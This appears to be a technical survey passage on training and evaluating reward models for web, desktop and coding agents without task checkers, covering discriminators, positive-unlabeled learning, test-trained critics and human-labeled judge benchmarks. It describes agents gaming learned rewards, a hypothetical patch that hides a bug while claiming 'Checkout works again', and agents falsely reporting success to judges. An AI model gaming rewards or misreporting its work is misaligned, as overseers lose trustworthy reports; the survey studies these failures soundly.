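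The method in the last row needs no checker. Żołna and colleagues paired each agent attempt with a different, randomly chosen instruction, which it almost certainly didn't fulfil, and trained a second discriminator to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. Developers construct the same kinds of failure for fixed reward models, so constructed failures remain useful even when the agent supplies fresh attempts. Swapping instructions on the demonstrations alone worked less well. Even with the full set of demonstrations, it reached only 53.1 percent success on the hardest task, apparently because the agent exploited a discriminator that had never been trained on an agent's trajectory.

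### Keeping successes out of the negatives

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) treats the agent's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of them succeed, standard positive-unlabeled learning estimates the loss on the failures as

(1 − η) × loss on failures = loss on all agent attempts − η × loss on demonstrations

where every term is the average loss from labeling those trajectories as negative. The subtraction cancels the penalty that successful attempts would otherwise receive. It works only if the agent's successes look like the demonstrations, so it gives little protection to a valid route that no expert took. The developer also needs an estimate of η, which changes as the agent learns.

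Fanconi and colleagues instead add the model's attempts to the positives if they reach the expert's final answer and to the negatives if they reach a different one. The negatives also include expert solutions with deliberate errors, so that some of them are in the expert's style. In a test on grade-school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, sorting attempts by answer agreement had a large effect.

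| Labels for the reward model | Problems solved after training | Correct solution scored above an incorrect one | Correlation of reward with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert positive, model negative | 31% | 62% | 0.18 |
| Answer agreement | 56% | 77% | 0.47 |
| Answer agreement and corrupted expert solutions | 56% | 85% | 0.54 |

The reward's correlation with format also dropped, from 0.28 to 0.11. With the simple expert-against-model split, the reward had therefore learned a good deal about presentation and fairly little about correctness. InversePRM uses the same split, and its expert and learner are different models that write out their reasoning with each action, so its reward could also have learned style. The gain in success shows that it learned something useful as well.

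For a shopping agent, the counterpart of answer agreement would be comparing the final cart with the demonstrator's. That works when the task has one correct result, but it would reject a different blue canvas shoe that met the request. (In mathematics, a reliable expert answer is effectively a task checker.)

Rewarding every token was also less stable than giving a single reward at the end. On the same mathematics problems, a larger model answered 85.8 percent correctly when trained with the single reward, compared with 70.1 percent with imitation and 38.4 percent with a reward on every token. An agent's action is a much larger unit than a token, so rewarding each step may cause less instability.

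The developer can also limit what the reward learns. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* compares trajectories only by features the developer selects. For the shoe task, these might describe the cart but not the route, though the reward would then miss anything the features omit.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the reward as a Python program that scores expert states above other states, then revise the program wherever it ranks them wrongly. A developer can read the program and see whether it checks the goal. With eight demonstrations per task, an agent trained with one such program succeeded 92 percent of the time on a set of BabyAI tasks. GAIL reached 31 percent with 2,000 demonstrations per task, and an agent trained on the true reward reached 95 percent.

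Perfectly separating expert from non-expert states didn't guarantee a good training signal. The programs did this on held-out data for every BabyAI task, but on one task, which involved opening a matching door, the resulting agent succeeded only 35 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent with the true reward. Separation can also be too easy, as in the phone experiments, where the positive examples came from the Clock application and the negatives from other applications. A program could have separated them by checking which application was open. Agents trained on the resulting rewards did learn the clock tasks, but the contrast is too weak to show that the reward would reject a timer set to the wrong time.

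### Learning from experts who make mistakes

If the demonstrations contain errors, a reward for resembling the expert also rewards those errors. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) uses positive-unlabeled learning but treats the expert data, rather than the agent's, as the mixture of good and bad behavior. Ranking methods are another option when someone can order the demonstrations by quality.

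Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start from a statement of how imperfect each demonstrator is. For demonstrator k, the developer declares a bound ε_k on how far that person's average return falls short of the best possible. A candidate reward r is feasible if

best possible return under r − return of demonstrator k under r ≤ ε_k, for every k

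Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of feasible rewards can only shrink or stay the same.

Suppose one shopper always gets the color right and the size wrong, and another does the reverse. The true reward gives half a point for each condition, so both shoppers fall short by 0.5. A candidate reward gives w for the color and 1 − w for the size, and neither shopper may fall short by more than 0.5 under it. The first shopper falls short by 1 − w, so w must be at least 0.5. The second falls short by w, so w can be at most 0.5. Only the true weighting meets both conditions, even though neither shopper ever completed the task. Pooling their purchases and rewarding whatever was most common could not recover this weighting, because no purchase had both the right color and the right size.

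A reward that gives every action the same score also satisfies the constraints, since no behavior can score worse than another under it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately weak baseline, such as the untrained model.

The experiment used arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others. When comparing a fully correct sequence of calls with a nearly correct one with at most one error, the learned model preferred the correct sequence in 63.7 percent of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2 percent with all five. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that fits a reward to the pooled behavior, averaged 32.3 percent, worse than the 50 percent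 expected from a constant reward. Its reward favored the dummy calls because they were so common.

This supports the claim that several flawed experts can together teach more than any one of them shows. But each task involved a single written response and no changing environment, and the experiment didn't train an agent on the reward. Even with five demonstrators, the model misjudged about a quarter of these near misses.

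The method also depends on the declared bounds. In the shopping example, bounds of 0.6 would allow any w between 0.4 and 0.6, while bounds of 0.4 would leave no feasible weighting. When the true bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance, which again requires some measure of success. The demonstrators must also make different mistakes. If every shopper ignored the price limit, a reward that left it out would satisfy all the constraints.

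## Judging software and tool-using agents when tests are missing

The reward models described so far mostly judge attempts by what appears on a screen. An agent that edits software instead leaves a record of commands, file contents and program output, and produces a change to the code, called a patch. An agent that calls business tools may change a database, for example by cancelling an order. The usual task checker for software is a test, a short program that runs the changed code and compares its behavior with what the developer expects.

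Suitable tests are much scarcer than code. For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 64,689 tasks from 358 code repositories, each with a human solution. They prepared runnable environments for only 11 repositories, which took about 200 hours of human work and produced 2,438 tasks with validated tests. The remaining tasks have a human demonstration but no working checker.

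### Two patches for one bug

Suppose the shoe shop's checkout program looks up discount codes in a table that lists SPRING10 in capitals. A customer buying the 45-dollar shoe types "spring10" and gets an error instead of a total with 10 percent off. Two agents receive the bug report. Each reproduces the error with a short script, edits the program, runs the script again and reports that checkout works.

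| Evidence in the trajectory | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | Converts the typed code to capitals before the lookup | Catches the error and charges the full price |
| Script after the edit | No error | No error |
| Total, if the script prints it | $40.50 | $45.00 |
| Existing tests, none with a lower-case code | Pass | Pass |
| Final message | "Checkout works again" | "Checkout works again" |

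Patch B suppresses the error but doesn't give the customer the discount. The two attempts differ only in the code change and the printed total, and the total helps only if the reward model infers that the customer should have received the discount. If the script doesn't print a total, the reward model can only use the code change to distinguish the attempts.

Patch A may be incomplete too, because it still crashes when a customer types a code that doesn't exist. A maintainer who wants an "invalid code" message would reject both patches. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) notes that what maintainers want may depend on offline discussions and project conventions that the written request omits. Some requests in the team's training data referred to private Slack conversations, and some tests expected a spelling mistake in the output. Tests can also be too lenient. *CodeMidas* (2026),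 a paper on a system for training coding agents, cites a study in which incorrect patches passed the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software problems.

### Scoring without tests and training without tests

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra et al., 2026) distinguishes execution-based methods, which run the code to judge a patch, from execution-free methods, which don't. "Execution-free" describes only how a method scores a patch. Most execution-free reward models for software learned from trajectories that tests had already sorted into successes and failures. They can score a patch in a project without tests, but training them required tests for thousands of other tasks.

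A developer with no checker needs another source of labels, such as demonstrations, users' reactions or a model judge. Good results from a reward model trained on test labels don't show that these sources would work.

### Reward models trained on test results

Pan and colleagues trained an early reward model of the first kind. It takes the problem description, the trajectory and the code change as input and answers "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is the reward. They trained it on 2,636 trajectories, half of them successful according to the tests.

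On the 500 human-checked tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 20.6 percent with one attempt, 29.8 percent when the reward model chose among eight attempts, and 32.0 percent when it chose among sixteen. At least one of the sixteen attempts was correct in 42.8 percent of tasks, so the reward model missed many available successes. The reward model also needed training examples from the agent it would judge. When it was trained only on attempts by stronger models, the success rate with selection leveled off at around 22 percent, compared with about 27 percent when the training data also included the agent's own attempts.

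In *R2E-Gym* (2025), Jain, Singh and colleagues compared a similar reward model with tests written by another trained model and run alongside the project's existing tests. On its own, their agent solved 34.4 percent of the same benchmark. Using the reward model to choose among 26 attempts raised this to 42.8 percent, and using the tests raised it to 43.7 percent. Combining the two gave 51.0 percent, because they have different weaknesses. The tests often can't separate patches, since many pass the same number of tests. The reward model gives those patches different scores, but it can be misled by the agent's own account of its work.

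The reward model's result fell from 42.8 to 37.6 percent when its input was only the final patch. Jain and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the model relies on superficial cues in the trajectory, since the patch alone determines whether the solution is correct. But a trajectory can also contain legitimate evidence, such as the 45-dollar total after Patch B. Removing only the agent's thoughts lowered the result to 41.4 percent, so most of the benefit came from the rest of the trajectory. The thoughts can also mislead the model. In one failed attempt that it accepted, it attended most strongly to passages where the agent said the fix worked.

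Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model on far more data, about 100,000 test-labeled trajectories from roughly 170 repositories. They also allowed much longer inputs. A limit of 32,000 tokens, typical of earlier reward models, would have fit only 12.5 percent of the trajectories in their test, while 128,000 tokens covered 99.5 percent. The table shows success on SWE-bench Verified when a reward model chose among 32 attempts.

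| Agent | One attempt | Chosen by the SWE-Gym reward model | Chosen by SWE-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 51.2% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

The older reward model had helped its own agent considerably but did not help these stronger agents. Its shorter input limit probably explains part of the difference, and the change of agent may explain the rest. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) also reports that learned critics of unfinished coding attempts can be sensitive to a change of agent or of the software the agent acts through.

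Models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse patches as the number of attempts grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong attempt with an extremely high score, which the model would then choose.

### Using the test-trained score as a reward

A reward model that is good at choosing among an agent's attempts can still be a poor reward for training. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that raised success by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to choose among attempts. Reinforcement learning improved steadily with the first but collapsed with the second.

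They explain the difference with two other measures, AUC and calibration. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. Calibration is how closely scores match success rates. In a calibrated model, about 70 percent of the attempts that score 0.7 succeed. The better reward model's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third as large.

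In the main experiment, Shum and colleagues combined tests with the learned score, which lies between 0 and 1:

- 1 + learned score, if the patch passes the tests
- 0 + learned score, if it fails them
- −0.5 + learned score, if the agent doesn't finish

A failed patch can score at most as high as one that passes the tests. The learned score ranks attempts with the same test result and provides a signal even when every attempt fails. The agent trained this way solved 54.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt, compared with 51.8 percent for an agent trained on the tests alone.

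With the learned score alone, the agent improved quickly at first but levelled off lower than with the combined reward. On four other benchmarks it did about as well as the agent trained on tests, for example scoring 33.0 percent against 33.3 percent on software in several programming languages. This is encouraging for projects without tests, although the reward model was trained on test results. An agent trained with a poorly calibrated reward model reached only 21.0 percent on the same benchmark. That reward model had 5,000 training examples and a different mix of data, so poor calibration may not be the only reason for the lower score.

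A step reward model can also use test results. *SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026) rewards progress by fixed rules that give credit for opening relevant files, changing the right file, getting good test results and avoiding repetition. The agent that wrote Patch B would earn most of this credit, because it worked in the right place and ran everything without an error.

### Learning from what developers keep

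Developers who use a coding agent leave evidence of success even when they write no tests. They may merge its work into their project, rewrite it or throw it away. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used this evidence to train a reward model, which they call a critic, for the OpenHands coding agent. They divided conversations into segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it had finished. Their main label was code survival:

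survival = lines from the segment that remain in the final merged change ÷ lines that the segment added or modified

Patch B's survival is 0 if a reviewer notices the patch and replaces it, but it can be 1 if nobody notices. Survival therefore measures what developers accepted, which may differ from what was correct.

Only 4 percent of the 151,837 segments had a survival label. To learn from the others, Wang and colleagues had a language model check each segment for 24 features, including insufficient testing, a misunderstood request and a user's demand to undo the work. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict both the features and survival. The training data also included 4,238 benchmark trajectories with test results, so the critic still relied partly on tests.

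A critic trained only on the benchmark trajectories had an AUC of 0.45 for predicting survival, no better than guessing. The best critic trained with real-world data reached 0.69. On the 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks where some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed, it chose a correct patch 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent for a random choice. Choosing makes no difference on the other 352 tasks, so the gain over all 500 is about 4.7 points.

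Predicting what developers keep and choosing correct benchmark patches were rather separate skills. A version that counted a segment as successful when at least half its lines survived had an AUC of only 0.54 on real outcomes, yet chose correctly in 72.1 percent of the mixed benchmark tasks. Wang and colleagues also conclude that survival is a better label than whether the project merged the work. Their preferred critics had AUCs of 0.69 on survival and 0.58 on merging, which is consistent with this conclusion, but without the 24 features the AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64.

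The critic's scores were used to select examples for an agent to imitate, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. After training, the agent solved 239 of the 500 tasks, compared with 233 before, a difference that could be chance. When the examples were instead segments whose code had fully survived, the agent solved 252, so actual survival was more useful for selecting examples than the critic's prediction of it.

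The Qwen Team chose to use developers' reactions without a reward model. It argues that a fixed reward model would miss much of what users want and that a stronger agent would exploit the gaps. A language model classified each user reply in 125,528 recorded trajectories as positive, neutral or negative. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0 percent were negative and only 3.5 percent were positive, because satisfied users usually just moved on to their next request. Such feedback therefore supplies many failures and few explicit successes, the reverse of most demonstration datasets.

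Training the agent to make approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely gave it a success rate of 59.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2 percent for plain imitation. This shows that the feedback was useful, but it does not show that a reward model trained on the same feedback would have done worse.

### Learning from ranked diagnoses of system failures

*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (Yang, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that diagnose failures in business computer systems by inspecting components one by one to find the original fault. The data contained 819 trajectories by agents based on six language models, covering 12 failure scenarios. The study used neither software tests nor a set of perfect demonstrations.

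The method first reduces each trajectory to a compact form. In one version, the state s records whether the agent currently considers each component the original fault, a consequence of that fault, or normal. The action a is the component the agent inspects next. A more general version uses distances between components in the system's network, so the result can apply to components with different names.

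A model judge then scores each diagnosis from 0 to 100 for how accurately it traces the path from the fault to the first symptom. One version of the ranking averages this with a second score, which is 100 if the agent found the original fault and 0 otherwise. The reward learning uses only the ranking of the trajectories, so the scores needn't be precise.

The reward comes from trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), a form of inverse reinforcement learning that explains why some attempts rank above others. It uses ARMAP's pairwise loss, −log σ(R(τⱼ) − R(τᵢ)) for a better trajectory τⱼ and a worse one τᵢ, but computes each trajectory's score by adding up step rewards:

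R(τ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Suppose two agents investigate an outage in the shoe shop. Both first inspect the website, which scores 0.4. The better agent then inspects the faulty database, which scores 1.2, while the other inspects the payment service, which scores −0.3. The totals are 1.6 and 0.1, and the loss is about 0.20. The shared first step cancels, so the model learns only about the second step from this pair. Neither agent has to be an expert, and both diagnoses may be wrong, as long as one is better.

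The next step is offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the recorded trajectories without new attempts. Yang and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action but keeps estimates low for actions that the data doesn't support. The resulting policy is a small network separate from the language model, whose weights stay unchanged. The policy steers the agent by suggesting components in the agent's prompt, removing unpromising ones from its list, or changing the order in which it inspects them.

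The test covered six further scenarios with 15 attempts each, and a scenario counted as solved if at least one of three sampled attempts was right. Agents steered by any version of the method did better than the original agent, though the simplest version's advantage wasn't statistically significant. One pruning version reduced the average input from 439,000 to 305,000 tokens. The policies also helped with code-related faults in the same application without retraining, which is some evidence that they transfer to a new kind of fault, but not that they transfer to unfamiliar software.

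Policies trained on the T-REX reward ranked above those trained only on whether the diagnosis found the original fault. But the T-REX rankings also used the accuracy of the whole fault path, so the advantage may come from richer labels as much as from the learning method.

The rankings depend on a model judge that is given the true chain of faults. The benchmark supplies this chain, often by causing the failure deliberately. In a real outage, nobody has this information when the agent starts work, and a judge without it might rank a fluent but wrong explanation above a correct one. The study removes the need for perfect demonstrations, but it doesn't show that ranking works without a trusted answer.

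Training for tool-calling agents can use similar privileged information. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model invent tasks, simulate the user and the tools, and give each attempt a reward of −1, 0 or 1. When judging, the model was given the user's full goal and the tools it had predicted the task would need. One agent's score on a test of multi-turn tool use rose from 0 to 7.88 percent. The reward came from a prompted judge rather than a model trained on demonstrations. Because the tools needn't exist as working programs, there may be no real database to check for the agent's changes.

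### Why demonstrations alone are harder to use for code

None of these studies trained a reward model for software agents only on successful demonstrations and constructed failures, and the evidence for that approach is much thinner than for web shops and desktop applications. The nearest example is SWE-RL, an earlier system described in *CodeMidas*, which rewards a patch for resembling the human solution. This method needs no tests, but resemblance is a poor measure of correctness when a bug has several valid fixes. If the shop's maintainer had converted discount codes to capitals on the web page, Patch A would look quite different from the maintainer's fix despite giving the same total.

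Labeling every step of an agent's failed attempts as bad would also create many wrong labels. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports a manual review of 20 failed coding attempts, in which at most 24 percent of the steps went in the wrong direction. The others were mostly useful exploration or harmless. JetBrains Research still used tests to determine which attempts had failed, but used a prompted critic to exclude the harmful steps when training an agent to imitate both successful and failed attempts. The agent solved 32.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30.9 percent when it imitated only successes.

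Constructed failures look more promising. A developer could take the successful discount fix, replace Patch A with Patch B, and rerun the agent's later commands. The new record would contain the faulty program's real output, which avoids the contradictions that edited screenshots create. But this requires a runnable copy of the software, and someone still has to confirm that the new patch is wrong.

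A model judge could do this, but it would have to run the program as well as read it. When the Qwen Team used a language model to evaluate whole software projects, the model often approved plausible but incorrect code after only reading it, and sometimes repaired the code before grading it. With instructions to test complete programs, leave the code alone and read more selectively, it picked the best of up to four projects in 67.4 percent of cases, up from 57.9 percent. About a third of its choices were still wrong, which is too many to use its verdicts as labels without further checks.

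The trajectories behind *SWE-RM* would allow a direct test of the demonstration-only approach. Researchers could train a second reward model on the same successes, replacing the real failures with constructed ones. They could then compare the two models on new repositories, using tests only for the final evaluation.

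## Testing the reward model against human verdicts

Software tests can show whether a reward model picked a working patch. Most browser and desktop tasks have no such test, so researchers compare the reward model's verdicts with those of people who have examined the same trajectories. This comparison is reliable only if the human verdicts are, and reaching a reliable verdict takes much more work than looking at the last screen.

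### Building the test set

Existing trajectories may have ambiguous instructions or labels from a faulty checker, so Sun and colleagues collected new ones for *OSReward* on the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Annotators explored each environment and wrote about 1,500 instructions. Other annotators removed those that were ambiguous or impossible to carry out, which left about 800. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted these. The variety of agents matters because a reward model might do well on one agent's attempts by learning that agent's habits.

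Sun and colleagues then labeled the attempts in four steps.

1. A program discarded runs that the environment had spoiled, for example through network failures or persistent anti-bot pages. This left 1,128 trajectories.
2. Three annotators judged each trajectory independently. They read every screenshot, action and thought, and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75 percent of the trajectories.
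3. Two senior reviewers examined each of the other 282 together and agreed on a verdict, without taking a majority vote.
4. The reviewers dropped 109 trajectories that still had quality problems.

The final set has 1,019 trajectories, of which 440 succeeded and 579 failed. The human work took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per trajectory kept. The annotators in *AgentHER* spent about a minute on each pair, so a careful audit of training data could take far longer than it would at their pace.

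Annotators also need a written standard of success. In *OSReward*, a detour doesn't matter if the agent reaches the right result, but a run that hits a permanent obstacle fails even if the agent behaved sensibly. If the user asks a question, the agent has to find or confirm the answer in the environment and then state it. An agent that correctly answers "45 dollars" when asked the price of the canvas shoe still fails if it never opened the store. Another team might reasonably pass that run, and a reward model trained on that team's labels would then score lower on *OSReward* because it learned a different rule.

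Sun and colleagues also built a harder subset. They re-examined 373 candidate trajectories, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, and kept 284. About 70 percent of these are failures, many of which look like completed tasks. During the re-examination, they also found 18 wrong labels, even though every trajectory had already gone through the full procedure.

### What other test sets label

Several other test sets use human verdicts, but the annotators answered different questions.

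For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed attempts by web agents and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, whether it had unwanted side effects, and whether the agent kept repeating the same actions. *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) added labels for individual steps. A step counts as correct if it makes eventual success more likely, and the steps were chosen to be hard to judge, such as harmful actions that look reasonable. Wan and colleagues labeled every step of the attempts in their test set, CUAStepBench.

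CUAVerifierBench, the test set from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, has separate labels for process and outcome. For example, if an agent finds the right shoe but can't add it to the cart because the store requires a login, the attempt gets full marks for process but fails on outcome.

| Test set | Trajectories | Who acted | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | 1,302 | Four agents on five web benchmarks | Success, side effects, repetition |
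| OSReward | 1,019 | Agents from four model families on four platforms | Success, plus two quality grades for successful attempts |
| CUAStepBench | 278 | Agents in 177 applications | Success, and the correctness of all 5,634 steps |
| CUARewardBench | 272 | Seven agents on OSWorld | Success, and the correctness of 346 chosen steps |
| CUAVerifierBench | 246 | One agent on two sets of web tasks | Outcome and process, separately |

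People agree less about process than about outcome. On the part of CUAVerifierBench that outside annotators labeled, Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 for process. A reward model that matches the process labels only this well may be as good as the labels allow.

Standards also differ between teams. CUAVerifierBench reports a review of 30 trajectories that the AgentRewardBench experts had marked as successes, in which the reviewers considered 8 to be failures. The sample is small, but a gap this large would matter more than most published differences between judges.

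Annotators should also work without seeing a machine's verdict. In the same project, outside annotators judged each attempt before and after seeing an automatic verdict with its reasons. They changed 16.6 percent of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed errors they had missed, or they may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation. Either way, a test that used the second set of labels would favor the system whose verdicts the annotators had seen.

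Plan-RewardBench, the set of paired tool-use trajectories by Wang and colleagues, tests ranking instead. A judge either compares the two trajectories directly or scores each one separately, preferring the higher score. The random-guess baseline is 50 percent. This suits best-of-N selection, but like the pairwise loss, it has no threshold for success, so it can't show whether a reward model would accept a failed trajectory.

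### Checkers also make mistakes

Comparing a reward model with a benchmark's task checkers would be much cheaper than comparing it with people, but the checkers make mistakes. In *AgentRewardBench*, experts confirmed 83.8 percent of the attempts that the checkers marked as successful, but the checkers marked as successful only 55.9 percent of the attempts that the experts considered successful.

One WebArena task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. Errors like this can change which agent appears better. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o according to the checkers (29.5 versus 25.6 percent), but a lower one according to human experts (33.3 versus 42.3 percent).

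*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 attempts that checkers had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed all of them, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including every case on which the models disagreed. The audit found that 15.3 percent of the failure verdicts were wrong. The agent had succeeded in 10.7 percent of the attempts, and the task itself was broken in 4.7 percent. For example, one OSWorld task involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

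| Benchmark | Failure verdicts audited | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

A 10.7 percent error rate is consistent with checkers missing 44 percent of successes, because the first figure is a share of failure verdicts and the second is a share of actual successes. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts and 250 succeed. Checkers with the precision and recall from *AgentRewardBench* would accept 140 of the successes and 27 of the failures. They would reject the other 110 successes, which would make up 13 percent of their 833 failure verdicts. The two studies also share data, since Dong and colleagues took 93 of their 150 attempts from AgentRewardBench. Their audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't measure how often checkers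 accept failed attempts.

These errors also affect training data. ExeVRM, the video-based reward model, learned from roughly 16,000 OSWorld attempts that the checkers had marked as failures. If 8 in 57 of those had actually succeeded, more than 2,000 examples trained it to reject successful attempts. Because the audit included few OSWorld attempts, the true number could be half or nearly twice that.

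When a reward model and a checker disagree, the checker is sometimes wrong. Wan and colleagues ran a language-model judge on about 1,000 trajectories and found 71 on which it contradicted the checker. People who reviewed these without knowing which verdict came from which system agreed with the judge more often than with the checker. A developer can do the same with little human effort by having people review only the disagreements, although this won't reveal errors that the checker and the reward model share.

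### How well 27 judges did

Sun and colleagues tested 27 general models as judges on OSReward, all with the same prompt. The two most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, came out in spring 2026, so newer models may do better. The table compares some of the judges with a rule that rejects every attempt.

| Judge | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard subset | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures rejected |
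|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% |
| Reject everything | 56.8% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% |

On the full set, the best judges matched the final verdicts nearly 90 percent of the time, while any two annotators agreed on 83 percent of trajectories at first reading. On the hard subset, no judge reached 70 percent agreement with the final verdicts, and the average was 52 percent. The best judge on this subset was only as accurate as the rule that rejects every trajectory, but it was far more useful because it identified most of the successes.

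The hard subset shows where judges fail, but it is a poor guide to how often they would fail in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues chose difficult cases and raised the share of failed trajectories, which lowers lenient judges' scores the most. The subset is also so small that the 2.4-point gap between the top two judges amounts to seven trajectories, too few to tell which is better.

The judges were also lenient on the full set. Across all judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent had left incomplete.

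Judges are less accurate on long attempts. Sun and colleagues also ran eight judges on OSWorld trajectories and compared their verdicts with those of the benchmark's checkers. For attempts of more than 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76 to 57 percent, and the share of failures they accepted rose from 20 to 37 percent. Some of these disagreements must be checker errors, but Sun and colleagues suggest that the last five screenshots often can't confirm that a long task is complete.

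A majority vote of the top three judges was only about a percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, because judges tend to make mistakes on the same trajectories. Lin and colleagues gained more by accepting a verdict only when three combinations of model and prompt all agreed. This raised precision on CUARewardBench to 89.8 percent, compared with 82.9 percent for the most precise single model. The published figures imply that this rule left about a third of the trajectories without a verdict. That is acceptable when filtering a large dataset, but it could bias the data toward easy cases.

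### Judges that look for evidence

Other systems give the judge a procedure for gathering evidence. The Universal Verifier, described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, writes a list of success criteria from the instruction alone, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and uses them to score the attempt. On the 106 attempts labeled by outside annotators, it accepted 8 percent of failures. With their original models, two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, accepted 60 percent and 40 percent. With GPT-5.2, which the Universal Verifier also uses, they accepted 28 percent and 26 percent.

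However, the Universal Verifier also rejected more successes, 31 percent compared with 12 percent for the older judges with their original models. On a second set of 140 attempts, it did even better at screening out failures, accepting only 1 percent of them. But its designer had refined it on that set over 32 rounds of experiments, so the result on the outside annotators' set is the fairer estimate.

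*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge choose what to inspect. If the machine is still available, the judge can read files and databases as well as screens. It can check further when the agent claims to have finished, but can't count that claim as proof. On the hard subset of OSReward, where only recordings are available, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.1 percent with VeriCUA and 61.6 percent as an ordinary judge.

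VeriCUA's accuracy was 3.4 points above that of Claude Opus 4.8, but this overstates how well it judged the attempts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, was 69.2 percent, slightly below the 69.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.8. It follows from VeriCUA's two scores that it rejected about 79 percent of the hard failures and accepted only 59 percent of the hard successes. VeriCUA was the stricter judge, which raised its accuracy because 70 percent of the attempts in the test had failed.

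The improvement was clearer with access to the machine. The table compares VeriCUA with an ordinary judge, both based on Gemini 3 Flash, using each benchmark's checkers as the reference.

| Environment | Failures accepted by the ordinary judge | Failures accepted by VeriCUA | Attempts VeriCUA left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
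| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 30% |

Sun, Yu and colleagues count undecided attempts as failures, which accounts for some of the reduction. But VeriCUA accepted a larger share of the successes than the ordinary judge on AndroidWorld and the same share on ScienceBoard, so it wasn't simply stricter.

### Whether judges believe the agent or the screen

The error analysis in *AgentRewardBench* includes cases where a judge accepted an agent's false account. In one, an agent asked to filter a list by a unique ID failed several times, then wrote that it had succeeded. The page showed no filter, but the judge wrote that the agent had applied it. In another, an agent opened the second product in the first row when the user wanted the one in the second row. The agent described its choice as the right one, and the judge accepted this.

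Sun and colleagues conclude from the OSReward experiments that this tendency is general and that judges rely far more on the agent's narrative than on the screenshots. Their main evidence is the input experiments described earlier, shown here with the share of verdicts each change reversed.

| Change to the judge's input | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots instead of five | Less than half a point | 5–7% |
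| No thoughts, but all actions | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No thoughts and no actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Same input, random sampling | Little change | 6–9% |

These results show that the text matters a great deal. However, most of the drop appeared only when the judge lost the record of actions as well as the agent's narrative, so the results don't show that the narrative itself matters much. Sun and colleagues never removed every screenshot, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge would do without seeing the screen.

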